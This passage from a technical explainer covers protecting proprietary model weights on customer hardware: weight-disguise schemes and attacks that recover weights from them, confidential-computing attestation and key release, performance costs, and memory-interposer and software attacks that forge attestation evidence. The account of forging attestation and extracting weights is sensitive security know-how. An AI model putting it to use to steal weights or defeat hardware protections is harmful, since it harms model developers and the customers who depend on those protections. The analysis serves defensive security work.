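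ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind much of lattice cryptography. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, but they only rewrote their own problem in LWE's notation, which doesn't make it equally hard. Liu and colleagues add that LWE requires random public numbers and independent errors, whereas ArrowCloak derives both from the same secret weights.

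A mask with more directions makes copying harder. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base, a small language model, using the task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. The copy agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs when the mask had 64 directions, but on 48%, no better than chance, when it had 512.

But the square matrices in this model have only 768 rows and columns. Removing a 512-direction mask takes about 786,000 multiplications for each input vector, while the original calculation takes 590,000. The TEE would do less work if it skipped the disguise and did the multiplication itself.

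Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four changes reduces to one general formula, and then designed an attack on that formula. They tested the attack on the general formula and on five published designs, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. The models had between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters. The attacker knew the public base model and had labelled examples amounting to 1% of the training data.

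| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the resulting model |
|---|---|
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights, using the new attack | 90.0% to 90.6% |
| The real weights | 91.1% |

Changing the secret keys often, which is normally good practice, can weaken the protection. Each change gives the device's owner the same weights under a different mask, and the owner can compare several versions to distinguish the mask from the weights.

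The tests used small classification models, and the main results come from a single run of each. The attack also uses the public base model to put the columns back in order. A developer who trained a model from scratch and never published a related model would be less exposed to this attack and to Liu and colleagues' attack. The attack on reused masks would still work, because it doesn't need a related public model.

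Zhou and colleagues also proposed a repair, which blends columns with one another and rows with one another. Against it, their attack reached only 62.2% on average, about what an attacker could achieve without seeing the disguised weights. The repair adds about as much overhead as ArrowCloak, though in the team's prototype both took around 0.9 seconds for just one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks.

However, they ran the old attack unchanged rather than designing one for the new scheme, and they claim no general security for it. ArrowCloak had also looked safe against the attack it was built to stop. The average also hides some variation. On one task, the copy of a 490-million-parameter model scored 67%, compared with 51% without the disguised weights, so those weights may still leak some information.

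*MirageNet* (2026), a newer design, hides real parts of a network among decoys. It is meant to leave an attacker who has up to 10% of the training data no better off than someone who can only query the model.

### Amulet's claim of zero information

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for a partial shield, that someone who watches the disguised model run learns nothing about the weights, however much computing power they have.

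Amulet multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices:

W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢ Qᵢ.

The Qᵢ at the end of one layer cancels the Qᵢ⁻¹ at the start of the next, so the calculation can stay disguised throughout. For each request, the TEE only masks the input and unmasks the result. In tests on models up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model. That was eight to nine times faster than running everything inside the TEE.

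The claim assumes that the TEE is perfectly secure, makes fresh masks for every request, and reveals only the final answer, not the probabilities behind it. Mao and colleagues do not try to stop people from collecting the model's answers to imitate it.

Preparing fresh masks could be a burden for a chatbot. It took 0.7 seconds per request for GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. If every token counts as a request, a 200-token answer needs 140 seconds of preparation, although the device can do this while idle.

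The design also doesn't fully support the claim. Amulet's proof considers each layer separately, and its formulas reveal some information. For example, GELU, GPT-2's activation function, gives the right result only if it receives the true numbers. Amulet therefore has to give the GPU the true intermediate values, which depend on the weights, although it shuffles them and hides them among scaled copies.

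Another leak appears when an observer combines matrices. Each attention layer, which relates the words of a text to one another, contains two matrices W_v and W_o. Amulet stores them as N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN, where N and S are secret. Anyone can multiply the two disguised matrices:

(N⁻¹W_vS)(S⁻¹W_oN) = N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N.

The result has the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the secret product W_vW_o, so an observer learns an exact fact about the weights without running the model.

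Neither leak is enough on its own to rebuild the model, and Amulet may well be harder to break than the schemes with patterned masks. But a proof that Amulet leaks no information about the weights would have ruled out every attack on them. Without that proof, Amulet needs the same adversarial testing as the other schemes.

### Dividing the model or the roles

Some designs avoid giving any one party everything it would need to recover the weights. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's owner, the customer with private data and the cloud company that runs the machines as three separate parties. The trusted execution environment (TEE) responds only to the customer, so the cloud company can't test the model with its own inputs. About 5% of GPT-2 XL's parameters stay inside the TEE, and random matrices disguise the rest.

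The security argument is informal. The cloud company sees four equations with five unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit. That stops it from solving the equations directly, but it could still look for clues in a related public model.

The disguise may provide such clues. When Frikha and colleagues used arbitrary random matrices, accumulated rounding errors caused GPT-2 Small to score 0% on a set of general-knowledge questions. With orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect, it scored 16.8%, compared with 16.0% for the unprotected model. But these matrices also preserve the length of every column and the angles between columns, so an attacker could compare those lengths and angles with a public model's. The arrangement also doesn't help a hospital that wants to run the model on its own machines, because the hospital would then be both customer and operator.

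Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, divide the model itself among many participants, who train and run it together but each hold only some of the weights. To stop someone from collecting the pieces one by one, the system regularly transforms them so that pieces from different times don't fit together.

For example, a model might have two weights, 6 and 5, which together multiply an input by 30. The system could store them as 12 and 2.5 now, and as 3 and 10 half a minute later. Both pairs still multiply by 30, but a thief who takes the 12 from the first pair and the 10 from the second gets a model that multiplies by 120.

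Transforming the pieces every 30 seconds adds 3% to the time per answer and 10% to the GPU memory used. By comparison, Yang and colleagues describe multi-party computation, an established cryptographic way to share a calculation among parties, as orders of magnitude slower than normal use.

The method has low overhead but requires a different kind of trust. Participants who together hold all the pieces could copy them at the same moment, and one person might pose as several participants. A hospital would also have to send its data, at least in processed form, through other people's machines. A ministry with no outside connection couldn't use the system unless it held every piece itself.

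## How does protected hardware run a secret model on someone else's machine?

Partial shields disguise the weights because a phone's TEE is too small to hold them. Servers don't have this problem. Recent Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs extend the protection to the GPU, which does most of the computation. The model can then run without disguise. The developer relies on the chips to keep the machine's owner out, and on a key service that gives the decryption key only to a machine that can prove what it is running.

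A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. Normally, the administrator of the physical computer can read the virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the administrator's software never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

### The three parties

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes a model owner, who has the weights, a data owner, who has the prompts, and a service provider, who runs the machines. Each wants to keep its secrets without trusting the other two. But the model can only run where both the weights and the prompt are unencrypted, so none of the three can have access to that place.

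A hospital that runs the model on its own premises both owns the data and provides the service. The developer therefore has to hide the weights from an organisation that controls the building, the network and the power supply.

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running proprietary models on hardware that the customer controls. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one working version, which combines AMD processors, NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and key-management software from Fortanix.

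### From an encrypted file to the first answer

The developer sends the hospital the encrypted weights and supplies a virtual machine image, which contains a small operating system and the program that loads and runs the model. The image should contain no secrets, because anyone who has it can examine its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic loader that receives the weights and the key only after it has started. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also calls for an image with remote login switched off and no administrator command line. The developer computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image, and registers it with the key service.

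The hospital's staff start the virtual machine. As the virtual machine loads, the processor itself takes a fingerprint of the software, called a measurement. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and only the virtual machine has the driver needed to operate it.

The virtual machine can't read the weights yet, so it requests the key from the key service. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the service's verifier responds with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Software in the virtual machine then collects evidence from the processor and GPU and ties it to the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU signs its report with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory and that no software can read.

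The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values. The developer has registered the value for the image, and NVIDIA publishes signed values for its GPUs. If both checks pass, the key service releases the key.

The model's key still has to reach the right machine. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them, and includes the public one in its signed evidence. The key service uses that public key to lock the reply containing the model's key. A dishonest administrator could write a program that copies out weights, start a genuine virtual machine beside it and forward the genuine machine's evidence. The evidence would pass the check, but only the genuine virtual machine could unlock the reply.

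The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The hospital could tap the connection to the GPU, so the processor encrypts the weights again before sending them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the GPU memory that receives them as a region that hardware firewalls isolate from the rest of the computer. A doctor can then send a question and receive the answer over the hospital's network, without the answer passing through the developer's network.

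| Step | Whom the developer must trust | What the hospital's administrators see |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights | Its own staff, and the cipher | An unreadable file, whose size hints at the number of weights |
| Start the virtual machine | The processor's maker | The software image, and the memory and power in use |
| Sign the evidence | The makers of the processor and GPU, who must keep forgers from obtaining signing keys | Messages to the key service, which they can block but not alter unnoticed |
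| Check it and release the key | Whoever runs the key service | A reply they can't unlock |
| Decrypt the weights | The chips, and the authors of the loading program | Encrypted traffic between processor and GPU |
| Answer a question | The same chips and program | The hospital's own prompts and answers, unless it encrypts them all the way to the virtual machine |

The administrators also see some traces of the model's activity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, found that the processor and GPU encrypt the contents of certain messages but not the details of how those messages are queued. The study calls the technology a major step forward, but says its proprietary parts still make it hard for outsiders to analyse. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer is therefore relying on a design that independent experts can only partly inspect.

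NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats the architecture does not protect against, including physical attacks on the machine and side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. The hospital can also switch the model off at any time.

### A genuine program can still be a bad one

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, a customer who finds that function can use it, and the attestation evidence will still be valid. The hospital has a similar worry, because the developer's program might send patient records outside the hospital.

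Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting the parties inspect the source code and then confirm that the finished program matches it. The surest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which the developer publishes the source code and the finished program, and the hospital compiles the source itself. If the two programs are identical, the developer hasn't secretly added anything to the finished one.

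NVIDIA expects most customers to accept signed software, agreed network paths and logging rules without unrestricted access to the source code, though it says high-assurance deployments may still require a review. It also states that the architecture does not protect the customer from a malicious software image supplied by the developer. The hospital would have to rely on its control of the network, for example by blocking all outgoing traffic except messages to the key service. That would prevent a bulk transfer of records, although a malicious program might still hide a little data in the permitted messages.

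A flawed loader can remain a risk after the developer replaces it. Suppose someone finds a flaw in the first version, and the developer releases a second. The hospital still has the first image. If the key service still accepts that image's measurement, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key legitimately and then use the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. To prevent it, the developer has to withdraw approval from the old version as soon as it learns of the flaw.

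### Who should run the key service?

The key service is the most attractive target in the whole arrangement, since its key turns the encrypted file into an ordinary copy of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

- A cloud company's key service, under the developer's account, is the most convenient. But someone who takes over that account could change the rules and give themselves the key, and so could the cloud company.
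- A machine that belongs to the developer removes this risk. The developer then has to build a secure key service itself and keep it reachable over a network.
- A TEE can hold the key service as well as the model, so that the key never leaves protected memory. The RAND Corporation's recommendations for models that governments might try to steal effectively require this. Some protected virtual machines have no lasting storage, however, so the service may have to run without interruption and keep the key in memory.

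In NVIDIA's flow, the developer uploads the key to a key service on the customer's premises. This suits a ministry whose computers have no outside connection, but it places the key with the organisation that the developer wants to keep from getting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the model owner who controls the key service can obtain the weights if only software rules restrain them.

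NVIDIA assigns key release to a separate party that does not administer the servers by default. It concedes that the architecture offers no protection if a key-release administrator is compromised. The separation may be weak in a small hospital, where the key administrator and the server administrator might share an office. A cautious developer would probably want the local key service to have its own protected hardware or be run by an outside firm.

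Checking the hardware through an online service makes the model depend on that service. Intel's service can check a processor and an NVIDIA GPU together, but it passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel doesn't issue the token that confirms the check. A hospital that restarted its server during such an outage couldn't run the model until the service came back.

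Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest recording every use of the key service. For especially risky models, the developer could also keep the service offline and connect it only when a machine has to load the weights. An attacker would then have few chances to send it requests, but after a power cut the hospital might have to call the developer, possibly at night, to have the service reconnected.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

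NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. Unless something else limits it, a virtual machine that has received the key can keep using it until the machine is switched off, even after the customer's contract has ended. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that addresses this problem.

The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and a custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The key service has to have a record of which manifest applies before a request arrives. Otherwise a customer could write a more permissive manifest, sign it and submit it with the request. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the details in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

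The check at startup resembles the one in NVIDIA's architecture, with a single-use challenge and a key locked to one virtual machine. The virtual machine then has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe the key from memory.

In a small demonstration that Siddique published, a program first reported an approved measurement, and the key service released a key. The program then reported a different measurement, as a modified program would, and the service withheld the key. The manifest was the same both times, so the change in measurement alone caused the different result.

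The demonstration tests only the logic of the rules. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the key service and the supposedly protected program run together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 automated tests all pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A pass therefore confirms that the software applies its rules correctly to the evidence it receives, and the developer still has to test the hardware separately.

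OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real chips, including an NVIDIA H100 and confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. Those servers were in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, where the customer has no physical access to the machine. A server in the customer's own building is harder to protect. Researchers have shown that someone can extract a signing key from a chip. They could then use it to forge evidence with a valid signature, which the key service couldn't distinguish from real evidence.

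Wiping the key is also hard. A Python program can mark a key as deleted while copies remain in memory, and Siddique acknowledges that the software's change of state doesn't prove the key is gone. A developer relying on expiry would have to check that the key and the decrypted weights are erased from both the processor's and the GPU's memory.

### How much speed does it cost?

The chips do arithmetic on decrypted numbers, so the calculation runs at nearly full speed. Most of the delay comes from moving data and instructions between protected parts.

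In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of running Meta's Llama 2 models on protected hardware. They compared TDX with Intel's older SGX, which protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine, and also tested an H100 GPU. The overhead was mostly below 10% with one processor or GPU. It grew when they spread a model over two processors, because the processors encrypt everything they send each other and the protected software placed data badly in memory.

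The strongest models need several GPUs, but the direct links between H100s are unencrypted, so protected data has to take a slower route through the host computer. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt these links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with protection on and off on a server with eight Blackwell B200s. NVIDIA has published its own results for the B300, a later Blackwell chip.

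| Hardware | Workload | Overhead | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, SGX | Llama 2 7B | 5–6% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One Intel processor, TDX | Llama 2 7B | 6–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | Llama 2 70B | 12–24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Intel processors, SGX | Llama 2 70B | Up to 230% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
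| One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1% or less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Eight B200s, training | Models of about 40 billion parameters | 10–13%, or 24% in one low-precision test | Asad and Grunseid |

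NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Intel supported the study by Chrapek and colleagues, and Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so all three groups have some stake in the results. Even so, their results for well-configured GPUs are similar. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal speed, but its own table shows throughput drops of up to 7.5%.

The 34–39% loss on a single B200 depends heavily on software. An unprotected GPU can start on the next token while the computer is still copying out the previous one. Protection makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated this delay by moving the copying to a separate worker.

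Another cost comes from sending instructions to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. One popular program for serving models, vLLM, sends about 185 instructions for each step of text generation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

Without protection, a step took 4.5 milliseconds in the test, so the added delay makes each step about 50% longer. Bundling the instructions removes most of that delay. Serving more users at once also makes the delay a smaller share of each step, because the step takes longer while the delay stays the same.

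With several GPUs, the overhead also depends on the length of the answer. When MiniMax-M2.7 ran on eight GPUs with a 1,024-token prompt, the overhead was 14.4% for a 256-token answer and 1.1% for a 2,048-token answer, although single runs like these can be off by about two percentage points. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt and much less for each token they generate. A hospital that wanted one-line answers would therefore lose more speed than one that wanted full discharge letters.

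Loading the weights is much slower than usual, but it happens only at startup. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one B200 would take about 52 seconds instead of 4.

Size may be a bigger obstacle than speed. NVIDIA supports protected links among up to eight GPUs, and eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight, leaving almost no room for the text it is processing. A larger model would need a second server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that case, but they explain that protection blocks the fast route GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data.

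Even the worst figure in the table is trivial compared with cryptographic obfuscation, which by the earlier estimate would take one chip 13 billion years to produce a single token.

### What hardware can enforce and obfuscation can't

The encrypted weights in a protected deployment are useless without the key, whereas an obfuscated program runs wherever someone copies it. The developer can attach conditions to the key's release. Some are already part of NVIDIA's architecture or the WCM, while others would need further design.

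| Condition | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only a particular chip | The key service accepts evidence only from listed chips | A record of each chip's identity |
| Only permitted software | The key service accepts only approved measurements | A careful review of the program, and prompt withdrawal of faulty versions |
| Expiry | The program wipes the key unless the developer renews permission | A trusted measure of time, and a connection for renewals |
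| A limit on queries | The program counts its answers and then stops | A count that the owner can't reset |
| Logs | The program records its use | Storage that the owner can't erase, or a connection to the developer |

Restricting which software can run the model does the most to protect its safeguards. The developer can build its filters into the approved software image. If a hospital removes them, the image's measurement changes and the hospital doesn't get the key. The hospital also can't fine-tune the model unless the approved software allows it. It can still distill the model or write prompts that get past the filters, as it could with a perfectly obfuscated model.

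A virtual machine normally gets the time from its host or the network, and the hospital controls both. Enforcing an expiry date therefore requires a clock that the hospital can't change, or at least a reliable way to measure how long ago the program last renewed its permission.

The developer also has to choose how often to require renewal. With a one-day interval, a customer whose contract ends loses the model within a day, but a hospital also loses it if its internet connection fails for more than a day. A ministry with no connection can't renew remotely. It could have a local key service with a trusted clock, or a courier could bring a signed renewal every few months. The developer then couldn't cut off the ministry between visits.

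A virtual machine can count queries in its protected memory, but the count disappears when the machine restarts. The owner could also start two machines, each with its own count. One solution is to limit how many answers the program can give each time it receives the key. For example, it might wipe the key after 10,000 answers and have to request it again. Restarting the machine or starting a second one wouldn't get around the limit, because each requires another release of the key, which the key service counts. A hospital that asks 2,000 questions a day would have to contact the service every five days, and would lose the rest of its allowance if the machine crashed.

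The key service can easily log when a machine received the key and which software it was running. From this log, the developer can learn how many machines are in use, but not what people do with them. In NVIDIA's architecture, the customer decides what to log and how long to keep it, and the developer sees neither prompts nor answers, whether the customer is a hospital or a fraud ring.

A developer could instead require a program that scans prompts for signs of abuse inside the virtual machine and reports only a warning or a count. The hospital could inspect the source code to confirm that the program sends nothing else out. Like the signed receipts for a sealed program, this would work only with a connection to the developer. The developer would still have to decide whether to cut off a hospital based on a warning alone.

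## Does hardware protection survive an owner who can open the machine?

The conditions a developer attaches to a decryption key work only if the evidence from the chips is true. In protected deployment, the potential thief controls the building where those chips are kept.

Chipmakers designed confidential computing for servers mainly with cloud customers in mind. Google's security review of Intel TDX lists the threats TDX should defend against: the host's operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, the BIOS and other programs on the same computer. A cloud customer worries about a rogue administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host, and trusts the cloud company to keep strangers away from the hardware. When a hospital runs a model with secret weights on its own server, the developer has to worry about the hospital itself, which controls physical access. The hospital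 has the server for years, can buy an identical one to practise attacks on, and can explain an hour's downtime as maintenance.

Servers also have weaker memory protection than some older PCs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's SGX for PCs could detect tampering with its encrypted memory and stop attackers from replaying old contents, but covered only 512 megabytes. To protect a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up these guarantees and switched to deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. Someone who watches the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats or changes, and Wilke showed in a dissertation that this can leak information about the data.

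### Attacks through the memory slot

A server's memory usually comes in removable modules. In 2025, academics built cheap interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a module and its slot and can watch or disturb the traffic. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices used in two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap to recover the key that signs attestation evidence for Intel SGX. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* notes that an attacker could then pose as genuine SGX hardware. The Battering RAM team, from KU Leuven and two British universities, broke protections on both Intel and AMD processors. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, so a developer could have avoided them by insisting on newer servers.

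TEE.fail, which the WireTap researchers disclosed in October 2025, works on the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) relays a report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires the attacker to compromise the core of the operating system. That requirement is a second obstacle for a technician in someone else's data centre, but not for a hospital that owns the machine, because it installs the host's operating system itself.

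Chuang and colleagues used repeated ciphertexts to work out the key used to certify an Intel processor's attestation evidence. They needed to observe only one signing operation on a fully updated machine. With this key, they could sign a report stating that any computer was running any program under TDX or SGX, even if it had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors hide the virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software, but the team read it directly from the memory connection.

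The same forgery undermined NVIDIA's check, although the team didn't need a signing key from a GPU. They combined forged evidence for the processor with genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer, which they presented as their own. A chat interface for language models then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) interferes with memory traffic instead of only listening to it. Its interposer makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. For example, if a memory cell contains 7 and the processor tries to replace it with 0, the 7 stays there. When the processor later reads the cell, the 7 decrypts correctly because it was once valid. The parts cost $159 per device, not counting labour, and the attacker needs only one brief visit to install the interposer. The rest of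 the attack runs in software. The researchers have published the board designs and firmware.

The team used discarded writes to attack TDX in two ways. First, they switched someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host copy its memory unencrypted, and then restored the original settings so that its attestation status did not change. Second, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of an approved program. The processor then signed the false measurement. Intel's stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, blocks the first attack but not the second. The team could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but they report forged evidence only for TDX.

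The owner of an AMD server may not need to open it. *Mior*, also from September 2026, describes an attack that uses only software. Whoever controls the host can misdirect the security processor's memory traffic during startup so that important protections stay off. They can then read a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, another software attack on AMD processors, recovers data from confidential virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

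| Attack | Access beyond control of the host's software | Cost of parts | Hardware affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Interposer on a memory module | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | A way past the memory protections |
| WireTap | Interposer | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A key that signs attestation evidence |
| TEE.fail | Interposer | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from protected programs |
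| DDRop | Interposer, one brief visit | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, unencrypted memory and forged measurements |
| Mior | None | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, and forged reports |
| SKYFALL | None | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Data from protected virtual machines |

### Why one key can matter more than one server

A thief who opens a server and reads its memory gets whatever that server contains, but one who extracts its attestation key can use the key on any computer and could sell it to people who have never touched a protected server. Every key service that accepts the stolen key's certificate is then at risk, including services run by developers who have never dealt with the hospital.

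Sharing a secret among many machines multiplies the damage again. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, a blockchain system whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX. They extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They didn't need the processor's attestation key. A developer who gives 500 hospitals the same model faces a similar risk, even if it encrypts each hospital's file with a different key, because every file contains the same weights and one theft is enough. If each hospital had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 99.3%.

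Revocation can limit the damage from a leaked key. Intel certifies a separate key for each processor and can revoke the certificate if it learns that the key has leaked. Any key service that checks for revoked certificates will then reject evidence signed with the leaked key. The service can also refuse to renew existing permissions. But the thief keeps any weights they have already decrypted. Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft, and KU Leuven (2025) warns that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

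Revoking one key also leaves the weakness in every other processor of the same design, so the thief can buy another server and start again. Intel could stop vouching for the whole generation, but honest hospitals would then lose their models too. DDRop is even harder to deal with, because the processor itself produces the forged report and no key has leaked.

Flaws in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, are easier to repair. AMD derives a processor's attestation key partly from the version of its security firmware, so an updated machine signs with a different key. If a firmware update fixes a flaw like Mior's, the developer can refuse evidence from machines running older versions, as it can with flawed loading programs.

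### Connections that end at another machine

A key service can also check genuine evidence and still send a secret to the wrong computer. TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted internet connections, relies on a certificate that identifies the server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studies versions of TLS that replace this certificate with attestation evidence. The person connecting then learns what software the server is running but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different machine that passes the same check.

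In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* brought this finding to a wider audience, reporting that connections could be diverted to a compromised machine. An attacker might open one server, forge its evidence and divert to it a developer's connections meant for a well-guarded partner. The partner's guards would not prevent this, because the attacker would never touch the partner's machines.

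*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem, relay attacks, in which a client accepts evidence from one machine while talking to another. It formally analyses seven ways of tying the evidence to a connection during setup and finds that none prevents these attacks. One of the resulting vulnerabilities has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The analysis allows for an attacker who has obtained a temporary key that the protected software generated for the connection. Obtaining the key doesn't necessarily require physical access, since a poor source of random numbers could make it predictable.

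The team recommends attesting after the encrypted connection is set up and tying the evidence to a secret that both ends share. On 4 September 2026, the company Privasys switched to attesting after setup. Later that month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* replies that the flaw affects one way of binding evidence to a connection and doesn't mean confidential computing is broken. Anjuna sells a competing design, but the distinction is fair. Developers can replace a connection protocol with a software update, but nobody can update the memory encryption in a processor already in a hospital. A developer would still have to check whether its own key service has the flaw.

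### Has anyone stolen a model this way?

None of these teams reports taking a large model's weights out of a confidential GPU. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys, forged reports and ran GPU programs without the protection they were supposed to have. They also used a chat interface to show that users could be deceived about the privacy of their prompts, which is a different harm from losing the weights.

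The distinction gives a developer little reassurance, though. The hospital already has the encrypted file. If the key service accepts forged evidence that a copying program is the approved loader, it releases the key, and the hospital can decrypt the file on an ordinary computer without breaking into the GPU. Whether the theft succeeds would depend on the key service, which might accept only listed processors, for example.

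DDRop might be a more direct route. Anyone who could switch the virtual machine into debug mode while it was decrypting the weights could presumably copy them or the decryption key. This is an inference from what the researchers did to other protected memory, and a real attempt might run into timing problems or lose data.

The nearest thing to a direct theft is an experiment on unprotected GPUs in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). The researchers used an earlier technique, TunnelS, to copy GPU memory over an underused connection to the host. From the copies they reconstructed models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. Confidential mode is meant to block that kind of access, but Jain and colleagues point out that it controls who may read a GPU's memory and does not encrypt what is stored there. Someone who bypassed those controls with laboratory equipment could find the weights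 in readable form. This would be much harder than tapping an ordinary memory module, because data-centre GPUs usually have their memory inside the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer.

### The manufacturers' answer

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results of TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and says it doesn't change Intel's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD has made exceptions, such as the updates it released in December 2025 against another attack that requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as extra protection for a problem outside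 the threat model.

Excluding physical attacks from the promise is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, but harder to defend given how the manufacturers market the technology. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article from October 2025, says that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not make the exclusion prominent, and that all three promote secure enclaves for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. It quotes a security veteran named Moore, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it’s the entire point". NVIDIA's reference architecture also excludes physical attacks, so if a hospital technician used an interposer to take a developer's weights, the developer couldn't say that the chips failed to do what their makers promised.

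### Which remedies would help?

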